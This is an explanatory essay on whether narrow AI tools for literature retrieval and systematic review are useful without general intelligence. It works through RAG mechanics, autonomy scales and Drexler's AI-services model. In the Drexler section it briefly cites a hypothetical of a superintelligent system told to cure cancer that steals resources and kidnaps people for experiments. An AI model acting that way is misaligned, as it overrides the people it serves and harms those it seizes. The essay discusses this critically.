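# Whether narrow AI that automates research and evidence synthesis can be useful without human-level intelligence

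## What the claim says and what its terms mean

Narrow artificial intelligence is AI built for one bounded kind of task, such as predicting the shape of a protein or sorting research papers by relevance. Most AI now used in science is narrow. The claim is that systems that retrieve relevant documents and use statistical patterns in data can have large practical value for doing research and synthesizing earlier findings, even without human-level general intelligence. If the claim is wrong, today's research tools are a stopgap, but if it is right, science can get much of the benefit of AI without waiting for human-level machines, and perhaps without anyone ever building them.

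### Basic terms

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network, a mathematical structure with billions of adjustable numbers. Developers train it to predict text, then usually train it further to follow instructions and to reason. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on LLMs. An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps and chooses its own actions and tools. Developers can turn an LLM into an agent by connecting it to software that lets it search the web, run code and use each result to decide the next step.

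A general-purpose model is trained on broad data and handles many unrelated tasks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 100 independent experts helped write, uses nearly the same definition. A narrow system handles one bounded kind of task. The physicist Anthony Aguirre, in *Keep the Future Human* (2025), adds that a narrow system needs retraining before it can do anything new. Some people call LLMs narrow too, because they are trained to predict words. Aguirre thinks this is misleading, because predicting text well takes so many different abilities that the training produces a general system.

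Human-level intelligence means competence across roughly the range of cognitive tasks that people can do. But people differ enormously in any given skill, as Aguirre points out, so there is no single human level. An AI system may also be far above people in one skill and well below them in another. People disagree about whether current models already qualify.

The claim does not depend on general-purpose models being weak, and as of December 2026 they are not. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by late 2025 the leading systems were passing professional licensing exams in law and medicine and answering PhD-level science questions as well as subject experts, though they still failed at some basic tasks. They have improved considerably since then. The best now often complete programming jobs that would take a skilled person a day or longer, and AI has solved famous open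 problems in mathematics.

### Three senses of "narrow"

The word "narrow" can describe a system's training, its task or its freedom to act, and a system can be narrow in one of these ways and broad in the others.

AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting a protein's structure from its amino-acid sequence, was trained on data about proteins and can't summarise a clinical trial. Aguirre lists it as narrow AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, however, counts its successor, AlphaFold 3, as general-purpose because researchers can adapt models of this type to other jobs, such as predicting how proteins interact or designing small ring-shaped proteins. Aguirre's classification is based on how the system was trained, while the report's is based on what people can do with it.

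A tool called otto-SR has a narrow task, but the models it uses are general-purpose. Cao, Arora, Cento and colleagues (2025), in *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models*, built it for systematic reviews, which combine the findings of many studies according to a protocol that the reviewers fix in advance. It screens articles for relevance, extracts data from them and assesses the risk that flaws in a study have biased its result. According to the team's project page, *Automating Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models*, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash converts the PDFs into structured text, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 does the screening, and OpenAI's o3-mini-high extracts the data.

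The clearest example of an AI system that is narrow in its freedom to act is still only a design. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system called Scientist AI, with one part that generates theories to explain data and another that answers questions and attaches probabilities to the answers. It could know about almost anything, but it would have no goals and take no actions in the world, and people would decide what to do with its answers. The paper treats restricting what an AI system knows and restricting what it may do as separate precautions. LawZero, the non-profit that Yoshua Bengio founded to build Scientist AI, plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, according to *How to keep AI in check?* (2026) in the Canadian outlet Be Giant. The proposal therefore shows that combining broad knowledge with little freedom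 to act is conceivable, but not yet that it is useful.

Systems that are more autonomous than they are general have existed for years. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) scores systems on separate five-point scales for autonomy and generality. AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, gets 3 for autonomy and 1 for generality. A Waymo self-driving car gets 4 and 2. ChatGPT-3.5 is much broader than either but gets 2 for autonomy, because a person has to start each task and check the output.

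| System | Training | Task | Freedom to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold | Narrow | Narrow | Only answers |
| otto-SR | Broad | Narrow | Runs a set sequence of steps |
| Scientist AI (planned) | Broad | Broad | Only answers |
| AlphaGo | Narrow | Narrow | Plays whole games unaided |

Freedom to act is also the easiest of the three to change. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) treats it as a design decision that need not follow from capability. The paper describes five versions of an agent, all with the same underlying model, responding to a request for help in understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. The versions differ in how much the user takes part.

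Other writers define "narrow" differently, and the choice of definition can nearly decide the argument. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) counts a system as narrow if people have to tune it to each new use, however many uses it has. By that definition, most foundation models, the large models on which other products run, are narrow, and the claim is close to trivially true. The EU AI Act, by contrast, defines a general-purpose model by its "significant generality" and its competence at a wide range of distinct tasks. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) quotes that definition and, for its own analysis, still counts such a model as general-purpose after a developer has fine-tuned it for a single prediction task. On that usage, very few of today's literature tools would be narrow. Writers also disagree about whether generality comes in degrees.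 *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of definitions, reports that Morris and colleagues sorted systems into "narrow" and "general", and that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel objected and proposed five levels, from mastery of one specific task to the entire suite of human cognitive tasks.

Good results from otto-SR support the claim if "narrow" refers to the task, but not if it refers to training, because three general-purpose models do all the reading. The same is true of most current research tools, so their success does not by itself show that generality is unnecessary. Showing that would require comparable results from a model whose training was also narrow.

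### A weak form and a strong form

The weak form of the claim is that narrow systems save researchers a lot of time on some tasks. The otto-SR results are a representative example of the evidence. Cao and colleagues ran the tool on 32,357 citations from five published reviews. It found 96.7% of the articles that belonged in the reviews, compared with 81.7% for graduate-level human researchers, and was about as good as they were at rejecting the rest. According to the project page, the team also reproduced and updated twelve reviews from Cochrane, a leading publisher of medical evidence reviews, in two days. The team itself estimates that the same work would take about twelve work-years by traditional methods. But the later version of the paper mentions a dual human review of the tool's output, and any count of the time saved has to include the time spent on that review.

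The weak form covers only some tasks, so one bad tool would not refute it. Careful timing on the tasks where these tools look best would refute it if it showed that people spend as long checking and repairing the output as they would have spent doing the work, or that they save time only by accepting worse reviews.

The strong form holds that narrow systems can give science most of what people expect general AI to give it. Aguirre comes close to this in a chapter called *Engineering the future*, which argues that AI tools can yield "(almost) everything humanity wants" without artificial general intelligence (AGI). Aguirre argues that nuclear physics does not need an AI nuclear physicist because it already has human ones, and they lack powerful tools. Aguirre concedes that a cure for all diseases would take longer without AGI.

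Aguirre's tools, however, include general-purpose models at about the level of a competent person, provided that people keep control of them. Aguirre wants to rule out systems that combine high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence. This is the strong form of the claim, but the systems are narrow mostly in their freedom to act, so evidence for it would not show that narrowly trained systems could do the same.

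The strong form would fail if general, self-directed systems produced a series of important results that human scientists with narrow tools could not have reached, or could have reached only much later. It is hard to test, partly because it relies on a comparison with what people expect of general AI, and those expectations vary widely. It also depends on how much delay counts as a loss. Someone who considers ten extra years without a cure a very large loss could accept every fact in Aguirre's chapter and still reject the strong form.

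### Placing the systems on one scale

"AI for science" ranges from search tools to robot laboratories. Ross King's *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) distinguishes four classes of system. An AI scientific assistant supports particular activities, such as literature search or data analysis, under close human direction. An agentic scientific system plans and carries out multi-step research on a computer, and may also write the report. A self-driving laboratory chooses, runs and analyses physical experiments within a human-defined domain. King reserves the name AI Scientist for a system that connects the whole cycle of forming a hypothesis from existing knowledge, testing it by experiment and using the result to revise it.

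King classifies some systems differently from what their names suggest. The AI Scientist, a program that takes machine-learning research from an idea to a finished paper, counts only as an agentic system. So do Co-Scientist and Robin, which use several LLM agents to generate hypotheses in biomedicine. Eve, a robot for early drug discovery, and A-Lab, which synthesises inorganic materials, are self-driving laboratories. Adam, an earlier robot that worked on yeast genetics, is an AI Scientist. AlphaFold is a predictive system, which puts it in the assistant class.

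King also proposes a scale of autonomy, which measures how much people have to intervene.

| Level | What the system does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Performs only the calculations or searches that someone requests | Everything else |
| 1 | Performs one bounded scientific task | Define the task and interpret the result |
| 2 | Links several tasks and may propose hypotheses or experiments | Select, approve and step in repeatedly |
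| 3 | Chooses and runs experiments and updates a model, within a set question | Set the objective and the permitted actions |
| 4 | Runs a research programme within a broad domain | Set high-level goals, resources and review points |
| 5 | Identifies important problems and invents new concepts and methods | Take no part in the discovery process |

By these descriptions, AlphaFold is at level 0 or 1. A tool like otto-SR falls between levels 1 and 2, since it links several tasks but people still choose the question and judge the answer. Co-Scientist and Robin fit level 2, because people are still involved in carrying out the experiments. Adam, Eve and A-Lab fit level 3. No system appears to have reached level 5, since King judged in August 2026 that none matched the breadth, depth and open-ended autonomy of a first-rate human scientist.

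A high level of autonomy does not make a system valuable. King insists on reporting autonomy separately from capability, generality and reliability, and remarks that a level 3 system may make an important discovery while a level 5 system produces trivial or mistaken work. A narrow system can still act on its own. Adam formed hypotheses, ran its own experiments and found things that were new to science, all within one small and highly structured area of biology.

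### Three views and four questions

There are three main views of the claim. One is that narrow systems are enough. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) argues that AI need not be general to be groundbreaking. Eric Drexler offered an older version of this view based on "AI services", which LessWrong's entry on the term describes as systems that deliver "bounded results for some task using bounded resources in bounded time".

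Others hold that the value comes from general intelligence, and that narrow tools are useful mainly as parts or products of something broader. King's paper lends this view some support, stating that machines can already automate the individual components of science and that the central problem is integrating them.

The remaining view is that automated synthesis is worth less than it appears, whether the system is narrow or general. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of such systems, observes that a system can automate research tasks without automating scientific judgement. *Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science* (2026) argues that the main constraint is the gap between what systems can propose and what people can trust, rather than the models' raw capability.

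The views differ on four questions of fact. The first is whether these systems draw correct conclusions from published evidence. Sceptics about synthesis doubt that they do, while the other two camps' positions mostly depend on it. The second is whether specialised tools do better than general-purpose models at the same job. If they do not, the case for narrow systems has to rest on cost, safety or control. The third is whether narrow systems can find new results or only rearrange known ones, and the strong form of the claim depends heavily on the answer. The fourth is whether faster research work leads to more useful results, or whether the time researchers save at the desk is lost later in laboratory work, clinical trials and regulatory review.

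## How a literature retrieval and synthesis system works

A literature system takes a question, finds relevant passages in published papers, and writes an answer with citations. Most current systems use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a language model answers from passages that a search has fetched as well as from what it learned in training. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether regular walking improves sleep in older adults. The papers and figures in this example are imaginary, but real systems use the same methods.

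Two systems, OpenScholar and PaperQA2, come up throughout. *OpenScholar* (Asai, He and colleagues, 2024) describes an open-source system that draws on 45 million open-access papers. *Language agents achieve superhuman synthesis of scientific knowledge* (Skarlinski, Cox and colleagues, 2024) describes the design of PaperQA2, an agent from the non-profit FutureHouse. Both ran on models that are now far behind the best, but newer systems still consist mostly of the same parts.

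### Searching by keyword

The oldest method looks for papers that contain the question's own words. Its standard formula, BM25, gives each paper D a score for a question Q:

score(D, Q) = Σ IDF(t) × f / (f + k₁ × (1 − b + b × L/A))

The sum runs over the words t in the question. f is the number of times t occurs in the paper, L is the paper's length, and A is the average paper length in the collection. The engineer chooses k₁ and b.

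IDF, or inverse document frequency, gives rare words more weight. Its simplest version is log(N/n), where N is the number of papers in the collection and n is the number that contain the word. If 10,000 papers out of a million contain "walking", its weight is the natural logarithm of 100, about 4.6. If 50,000 contain "sleep", its weight is 3.0. A word in every paper has a weight of zero. Stanford NLP's *Okapi BM25* explains that another version of IDF turns negative for words in more than half of the papers, and that engineers can prevent this by setting a floor of zero.

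The fraction limits how much repeating a word can raise a paper's score. With k₁ at 1.5 and a paper of average length, one mention of a word counts for 0.40 of its weight, two mentions for 0.57 and ten for 0.87. The fraction never reaches 1, however many mentions there are. The b term corrects for length, since a long paper tends to contain more of every word. With b at 0.75, two mentions in a paper of twice the average length count for 0.43 instead of 0.57. Setting b to 1 would apply the full correction, but engineers usually keep it lower because some papers are long because they cover more material. The theory behind BM25 does not determine either setting. Stanford NLP recommends tuning them on a test collection and gives 1.2 to 2 as a reasonable range for k₁.

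A paper of average length that mentions "walking" three times and "sleep" five times scores about 5.4 on those two words. A trial titled "A step-count programme for insomnia in people over 65" could score zero, although it answers the question.

### Searching by meaning

An embedding model can find that trial. It is a neural network that turns a text into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and its training gives texts about similar things vectors that point in similar directions. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity:

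cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The computer calculates a · b by multiplying the matching numbers in the two vectors and adding the results. It then divides by the vectors' lengths, |a| and |b|, so that only their directions affect the similarity. Suppose each vector had just two numbers and the question's vector were (0.8, 0.6). An insomnia trial at (0.6, 0.8) would have a similarity of 0.96, while a paper on walking robots at (0.8, −0.6) would have 0.28, even though it shares a word with the question.

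Asai and colleagues prepared OpenScholar's passages in advance by splitting each paper into 250-word blocks, attaching the paper's title to each block, and computing vectors for all of them, about 234 million in total. When a question arrives, the system only has to compute a vector for the question and fetch the 100 nearest passages.

The method finds paraphrases because words like "sleep" and "insomnia" occur in similar contexts in the training text. But the model encodes each passage separately from the question, so the vector can lose details that matter to the question, such as the participants' ages. A passage reporting that walking improved sleep may also have nearly the same vector as one reporting that it did not, because both are about walking and sleep. This doesn't harm the search, since a reviewer wants both passages, but it means that a high similarity score is not evidence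 that a passage supports a claim.

The length of the vectors also limits which sets of papers a search can return together. Suppose each embedding were a single number, with three papers at 1, 2 and 3 on a line. No question could have the papers at 1 and 3 as its two nearest, because the paper at 2 would always be nearer than one of them. *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval* (2025) proves that, for any fixed vector length, some collections contain sets of documents that no query can rank together at the top. The proof applies to systems with one vector per text. It does not cover searches that can tolerate a few mistakes, and it does not show which kinds of combination will fail, which is a problem for a review that needs every relevant trial.

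Relevant papers may also share little wording or subject matter with the question. Ding, Zhao and colleagues (2025) observe in *SciRAG* that similarity search often misses foundational work, important replications and later applications, which citations would have revealed.

### Merging and reranking the results

Many systems run both kinds of search. *SQuAI* (Besrour, He and colleagues, 2025) adds the two scores together, weighted 0.35 for keywords and 0.65 for embeddings. Suppose both scores run from 0 to 1. The insomnia trial, with 0 for keywords and 0.9 for meaning, gets a combined score of 0.585. A paper that uses the question's words but is less close in meaning, with 0.8 and 0.5, gets 0.605. Both stay near the top, whereas a keyword search alone would have missed the insomnia trial.

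PaperQA2 attaches a short keyword vector to each embedding, so one comparison covers both the keywords and the embedding. OpenScholar adds candidates from a web search and from Semantic Scholar, a free index of papers. A language model turns the question into keywords for the Semantic Scholar search.

The resulting list can run to several hundred passages, many of them useless. A reranker puts them in a better order by processing the question together with each passage, which captures details that are lost when they are turned into separate vectors. This would take too long for 234 million passages but is practical for a few hundred. OpenScholar then keeps at most three passages from any one paper and gives some weight to citation counts. For the walking question, this would favour well-known older trials over a large new one that nobody has cited yet.

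PaperQA2 uses an LLM to summarize whatever bears on the question in each of the 30 best chunks of text and score its relevance out of ten. Each summary is less than a fifth as long as the chunk, so the system can consider much more text. But the model that writes the final answer receives only the summaries, so an error in a summary carries through to the answer. SQuAI asks an LLM whether each document is relevant and uses the difference between the log-probabilities of "Yes" and "No" as the score.

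### Measuring what a search finds

Suppose 20 of the 1,000 papers in a collection are relevant, and a system returns 30 papers, of which 18 are relevant. Four measures describe the result.

| Measure | Meaning | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity (recall) | Share of the relevant papers that the system finds | 18 / 20 | 90% |
| Specificity | Share of the irrelevant papers that it rejects | 968 / 980 | 98.8% |
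| Precision | Share of the returned papers that are relevant | 18 / 30 | 60% |
| F1 | Harmonic mean of precision and sensitivity | 2 × 0.6 × 0.9 / (0.6 + 0.9) | 0.72 |

Two in five of the returned papers are irrelevant in this example, even though specificity is high. Precision falls further when relevant papers are rarer, and Li, He and colleagues (2026) note in *Automating literature screening and knowledge synthesis with large language models* that they can make up less than 1% of the records in a review. If 100 papers out of 10,000 are relevant, a system with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity returns 90 relevant papers and 495 irrelevant ones, a precision of about 15%.

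Sensitivity matters most in a systematic review because people can discard an irrelevant paper at the next stage, but they never see a relevant one that the system left out. Li and colleagues therefore consider F2, which gives sensitivity more weight, better suited to screening than F1. Because neither score counts the papers that a system correctly rejects, they also use balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity. However, balanced accuracy can be high even when precision is low. The system with 15% precision has a balanced accuracy of 92.5%.

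### Writing an answer and checking its citations

Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, introduced RAG with a formula for the probability of an answer y to a question x:

p(y|x) ≈ Σ p(z|x) × p(y|x, z)

The sum runs over the top few passages z. The search supplies p(z|x), the probability that z is the right passage to use, and the language model supplies p(y|x, z), its probability of answering y after reading z. Suppose the search assigns a probability of 0.7 to the insomnia trial and 0.3 to another paper. If the model would answer "yes" with probability 0.8 from the trial and 0.1 from the other paper, the overall probability of "yes" is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.59.

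This formula let Lewis and colleagues train the search and the language model together from questions and answers alone. Nobody had to mark the right passages, because training raised the scores of passages that made the correct answer more likely.

OpenScholar and PaperQA2 put the best passages or summaries into a single prompt instead of calculating this sum. The language model writes from all of them, so no explicit probability governs how much each passage counts. Adding passages does not always help. Asai and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B, a small general-purpose model, gave better answers with ten passages than with five, but its answers got worse beyond ten.

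A model given retrieved passages can still answer from memory. On one standard set of questions, the system that Lewis and colleagues built was right 11.8% of the time when none of the retrieved passages contained the answer. This is useful in a quiz but a problem in a literature review, because a claim from memory has no source and looks just like a claim that has one.

OpenScholar revises and checks its draft before giving a final answer. The language model writes an answer with citations, then up to three comments on how to improve it. If a comment identifies missing material, the model writes a new query and the system fetches more passages before the revision. Finally, the same model finds statements that need a source but lack one, and adds citations. Because it looks for these sources after the sentences are written, it may choose passages that are on the same topic but don't support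 the statements.

Asai and colleagues measured citation recall, the share of statements needing support that have it, and citation precision, the share of citations that support their statement and are necessary. They also removed the system's components one at a time and tested it on computer science questions. Without the reranker, the GPT-4o version's citation F1, which combines recall and precision, fell from 39.5 to 22.9 out of 100. Without the final citation check, it fell to 30.6. In the version with a smaller model, the reranker mattered even more and the check much less. Good citations seem to depend at least as much on finding the right passages as on checking the citations afterwards.

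PaperQA2 relies more on restrictions in the prompt. The model may cite only the sources the system supplies, and it must reply that it cannot answer if they are insufficient. This makes invented references much less likely, but a real reference may still fail to support the sentence that cites it. Human graders found this problem in 13.5% of the statements they checked in PaperQA2's articles about genes. SQuAI shows the supporting sentences alongside the citations, so readers can check a claim without opening the paper.

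### The loop of a deep research agent

A deep research agent is an LLM agent that searches over many steps and writes a cited report. For the walking question, it might plan separate searches for trials and observational studies. After finding the insomnia trial, it could search again using the trial's term "step count" and follow the trial's references. It would write the report once further searches found little new.

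PaperQA2 works this way, with four tools for searching, gathering evidence, following citations and writing an answer. Skarlinski and colleagues prompted the model to answer once it had at least five pieces of evidence from more than one source, or had tried a few times. They compared the agent with a version that always took the same steps in the same order. The fixed version was significantly less accurate, which they attribute to the agent's ability to change its keywords after seeing how many relevant papers a search returns. In the most accurate runs, the agent averaged only 1.26 searches per question and followed citations about once in every two questions. The team had written each question so that its answer appeared in one paper, and a broad question like the one about walking would probably need more searching.

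An agent can include very simple parts, such as the citation tool, which selects papers by counting citation links. The tool starts from the papers with the most relevant summaries and collects the papers that they cite or that cite them. By default it keeps only those with links to at least a third of the starting papers, up to a limit of twelve.

SciRAG has a more elaborate loop. It first outlines an answer, then critiques its draft and runs more queries, some to explore a point in more depth and others to cover a separate part of the question. An LLM also labels parts of each abstract as theory, method, experiment or application, and ranks papers by how well they connect into a chain of reasoning.

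The model's output largely determines when each of these loops stops, so two runs on the same question may involve different searches and different papers. Systematic reviewers fix their search in advance partly so that other people can repeat it.

### The stages of a systematic review

Each stage of a review asks something different of a machine.

| Stage | In the walking review | What it asks of a machine |
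|---|---|---|
| Protocol | Define "older", "regular walking" and "better sleep" | Judgement about the question |
| Search | Query several databases and remove repeated records | Matching |
| Screening | Keep the trials that meet the criteria | Matching, with judgement in borderline cases |
| Data extraction | Copy out sample sizes, effects and standard errors | Extraction |
| Reconciliation | Work out which reports describe the same trial | Judgement about conflict |
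| Quality appraisal | Decide whether dropouts biased a result | Judgement about quality |
| Pooling | Calculate a weighted average | Arithmetic |
| Conclusion | Say how certain the answer is | Judgement about quality and conflict |

Screening is the easiest stage to automate at scale. Li and colleagues give an LLM each title and abstract with the inclusion and exclusion criteria, and the model returns a decision and a reason. They estimate that a person reading two records a minute would need 83 hours for 10,000 records, while the model needs about four minutes. Older tools don't use an LLM. In ASReview, for example, a reviewer labels some records, and a small classifier learns from the labels which of the remaining records are most likely to be relevant and moves them to the top. It updates the ranking as the reviewer labels more. Such a classifier is narrow in both training and task, but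 it needs new labels for every topic.

Ordinary RAG is a poor fit for data extraction because it fetches only the top passages, and a review needs all the evidence. *SLIDERS* (Joshi, Shethia and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that first checks every chunk of every document for relevant content. Only if it finds some does it copy values into a table, along with the text that supports them. This check is needed because a model that has to fill in a form tends to invent a plausible value for an empty field.

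An LLM agent then writes database code to clean up the resulting table, which is messy. It looks for four situations. In the walking review, a conference abstract and a journal article might report the same trial, so the agent would merge their records. If one report gave the sample size and another the effect, it would combine them. If two reports gave different effects for the same outcome, it would have to choose, and it is instructed to prefer figures it can quote directly over figures it has to calculate. But if one report measured sleep at six weeks and the other at six months, the results would not really conflict, and the agent should keep both records. The system's two largest tests used Wikipedia articles and company filings, so they give little indication of how well it would reconcile clinical trials.

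These systems are limited by which papers they can access. PaperQA2 skips papers whose full text it cannot obtain. When OpenScholar's web search finds a paper that is not open-access, it uses only the abstract. A reader of the final answer may have no way of knowing that the system could not read the full text of an important trial because it was behind a paywall.

Quality appraisal is harder still. If a third of the walkers in a trial dropped out, the paper may report the number, but a reviewer has to work out whether the people who left were those who slept badly, which requires knowledge of how trials go wrong. *A two-stage RAG-LLM pipeline for roadmapping neuroscience research in operational environments* reports that LLMs approach human accuracy at structured extraction but have difficulty with tasks that require deep inference about a field.

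Conflicts between papers can also be hard to interpret. PaperQA2 has an extension called ContraCrow, which extracts the claims in a paper and rates how strongly other papers contradict each one. It flagged a claim that a certain protein occurs only in the fluid inside cells, and more recent research had found the protein elsewhere. Skarlinski and colleagues caution that a contradiction does not show which claim is wrong, and may only reflect how knowledge has changed.

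### Pooling the results

Suppose the walking review ends up with two trials. One finds that walking improved sleep by 0.30 standard deviations, with a standard error of 0.10. The other finds an improvement of 0.10, with a standard error of 0.20. The standard error measures how far chance may have shifted a result, so the more precise trial should count for more. The usual method is to weight each trial by one divided by the square of its standard error:

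- The weights are 1 / 0.10² = 100 and 1 / 0.20² = 25.
- The pooled effect is (100 × 0.30 + 25 × 0.10) / 125 = 0.26.
- Its standard error is 1 / √125, or about 0.09.

The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.08 to 0.44, so walking appears to help. This calculation can be done on a pocket calculator, without AI.

Now suppose a third trial, in care homes, found that walking made sleep worse by 0.10, with a standard error of 0.10. Including it lowers the pooled effect to 0.10, with an interval from about −0.03 to 0.23, so reviewers can no longer conclude that walking helps. The formula cannot determine whether the trial belongs. That depends on whether people in care homes count as the same population and whether supervised walks count as the same treatment.

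*Ontology-constrained multi-LLM scoring of hypothesis support in the predictive processing literature* explains that traditional meta-analysis, which pools study results statistically, generally uses studies with the same techniques and experimental set-up. When methods differ widely, there may be no agreed way to compare the results. Statisticians can allow for some real variation between trials by adding a term to each trial's variance, which widens the confidence interval, but they still have to decide which trials to include.

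Mistakes at earlier stages also pass into the result. If the system failed to notice that two publications described the first trial and entered it twice, the pooled effect of the original two trials would rise to 0.28 and its standard error would fall to 0.07, making the review look more certain than it should. Bias also passes into the result because the weights depend only on precision, so a large, badly run trial can outweigh a small, careful one.

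### Which parts need a general-purpose model

BM25, cosine similarity, citation counting and pooling are formulas. OpenScholar's embedding model and reranker are neural networks with narrow tasks. They have 110 million and 340 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), which is tiny by current standards. Asai and colleagues trained both further on scientific text. The reranker runs without a general-purpose model, but the team used one, Llama 3 70B, to write its practice questions and score the passages it learned from.

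These systems use a general-purpose model for almost everything else, including planning searches, summarising passages, screening against written criteria, extracting data, resolving conflicts and writing the answer. OpenScholar's own 8-billion-parameter writing model is only a partial exception. It is Llama 3.1 8B with additional training on examples from a larger Llama model, and half of that training data came from outside science.

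One test of PaperQA2 suggests that its accuracy depends heavily on the model that summarises and scores the passages. When Skarlinski and colleagues used GPT-3.5-Turbo or Llama 3 70B for this step, the system was less accurate than when it skipped the step. GPT-4-Turbo, a stronger model, made it considerably more accurate. Small models have improved greatly since 2024, so many of them might now improve accuracy too. It is also unclear whether the weaker models lacked general intelligence or only the ability to understand biology papers, which a more narrowly trained model could perhaps acquire.

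## The view that narrow systems are enough

Current literature tools rely on general-purpose models, and people who think narrow systems are enough respond to this in different ways. Some think a model's breadth doesn't matter as long as its job is limited. Others want AI to specialise, and still others argue that a shortage of intelligence is not what holds science back.

### Drexler's AI services

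The most detailed version of the view is in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a report by Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for work on nanotechnology. The report describes AI systems as products of research and development that people use for particular tasks, such as translating a text or recognising a face. Drexler calls these systems services. Some act in the world, as a self-driving car does, but each has a limited job. He was arguing against a common picture of advanced AI, in which developers build a single agent that improves itself until it outperforms people at everything.

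Drexler distinguishes two meanings of "intelligence", the ability to learn and competence at a task. People call a child intelligent for learning quickly, and an expert intelligent for solving hard problems. The expert could still solve those problems if a drug stopped them from forming new memories. Learning and competence usually go together in people, but AI developers routinely separate them. They train a system and then release a fixed version that does its job without learning further. They can also pool the experience of thousands of copies, as makers of self-driving cars do, and use it to train the next version. On this view, a system that designs proteins doesn't need the ability to learn law, because the learning happens in the development process.

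The next step is to show that automating research doesn't require a general agent. Drexler applies the argument to research on AI itself:

- Advances in AI will make it possible to automate all human tasks, a few at a time.
- The parts of AI research that people still do are human tasks.
- Therefore, advances in AI will make it possible to automate all of AI research, a few tasks at a time.

Designing a chip, building a benchmark and searching for a better training method are separate jobs, and none requires competence at everything. By 2018, programs could already design some kinds of neural network better than human specialists did. AI could therefore speed up its own development without any single system rewriting itself.

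The conclusion follows from the premises, but the first premise assumes, without support, that bounded services could choose good research questions. Someone who believes that this takes general intelligence will doubt the premise.

Drexler describes how such services might work together in engineering design. One program talks with the client and turns requests and sketches into an informal description, and another turns the description into a technical specification. The core of the system repeatedly generates candidate designs, simulates them and scores them against the specification, keeping useful results in a library for later projects. Other programs help people screen the finished designs before anyone builds them. Drexler expects real systems to divide the work more finely, since designing a circuit and synthesising a molecule require different methods.

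The report treats medical research in the same way. It quotes an example from Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher, in which someone tells a superintelligent system to cure cancer and it steals resources and kidnaps people to experiment on. Drexler finds it hard to imagine developers training a system on "curing cancer" as one task. Even a single diagnostic test draws on many kinds of expertise, and medical research also involves allocating funding, reviewing proposals and running trials. Different systems could help with each. Patients, doctors and regulators would keep their roles, because Drexler counts human oversight as part of the task.

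Drexler's full name for the model is Comprehensive AI Services, or CAIS, and "comprehensive" means that the collection of services as a whole is general. In a 2018 talk, also called *Reframing Superintelligence*, he said that the C in CAIS "does the work of the G in AGI". One of the services is developing new services, so when a job comes up that no existing system can do, the collection can produce a system that does it.

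The complete model is therefore a way of organising general intelligence rather than doing without it. It supports the weak form of the claim, because each service can save researchers time whether or not the others exist. It gives less support to the strong form, because an incomplete collection can't do some research tasks, and a complete one amounts to general AI without a general agent. A defender of the strong form could accept an incomplete collection and say, as Aguirre does, that human scientists can do the rest. The argument then depends on how much work would be left to those scientists, which Drexler's model doesn't settle.

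The services may also need very broad knowledge. Drexler's main example is a translation system, which would translate a chemistry book better if it had a deep knowledge of chemistry, and a novel better if it had a deep knowledge of people. With very broad training, it could in principle have superhuman knowledge of every field while its task and its freedom to act stayed narrow.

### Whether research divides into services

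Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, agreed with part of this in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019). Ngo expected AI services to be able to replace people in most intellectually difficult jobs well before anyone built a single superhuman system, but doubted that they could compete with a unified system in the long run, because many complex tasks don't divide cleanly. Writing the comments was one example. Ngo had to keep in mind an overall impression of Drexler's ideas, drawn from conversations, essays and background knowledge, and this impression kept changing during the writing. Ngo could not see how one service would do the understanding and pass it to another that did the writing.

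A systematic review is close to the best case for Drexler's view because it has separate stages. Developing a new theory is much more like Ngo's example.

Ngo accepted that a general system could have parts, as the brain does, but objected to parts whose roles people must specify or at least understand, because systems that learn their own internal organisation had often done better. Someone or something also has to combine the services for each new problem. Ngo thought this would require a broad understanding of the world and possibly very long plans, in which case the coordinator could become the kind of general agent that Drexler hoped to make unnecessary. Drexler could reply that the coordinator would also consist of smaller services, but they would still disagree about whether coordination can be divided cleanly into such services.

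Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, expected that once developers had enough computing power and data to train a single system on a whole task, it would perform better than a collection of services, as had already happened in computer vision and language processing. Shah expected collections to come first, because they need less computing power, and to cope better with unfamiliar situations. Single systems would then replace them on one task after another, while people put together new collections for harder tasks.

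Shah also questioned how far learning can be separated from competence. After developers stop adjusting a system and release it, it may still pick up new abilities by reading, planning and storing notes. Today's deep research agents already do some of this. Testing a system before release therefore reveals less about what it will be able to do than Drexler's account suggests.

Drexler answered that organic synthesis, celestial mechanics and ancient Greek have few direct connections, so a system gains little from combining them closely. Any mechanism that let one large system combine such skills could also connect separate services. Shah suspected that the fields look so separate partly because human minds are limited. Experiments can help answer this question by testing whether training in one field greatly improves performance in distant ones. If it does, unified systems have a lasting advantage.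 Otherwise, specialists should be able to keep up.

When Drexler returned to the subject in 2023, the forecast of specialised systems for specialised services had proved wrong in one respect, because a single LLM could translate, summarise, write code and answer medical questions. Drexler conceded that this weakened the argument that a general system would be too complicated to develop, and that general agents might be easier to build than the report had suggested. But Drexler thought the services model still fitted, because people mostly used LLMs for bounded tasks and developers adapted them to particular jobs with further training or instructions, and still knew of no persuasive argument that one powerful agent would be worth more than an equally capable group of task-focused ones.

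Under the reassessment, a system in effect counts as narrow if its task is narrow, even if its training was not. That describes a tool like otto-SR well, but it is no longer a reason to think that scientists could have managed without general-purpose models.

### The case for specialisation

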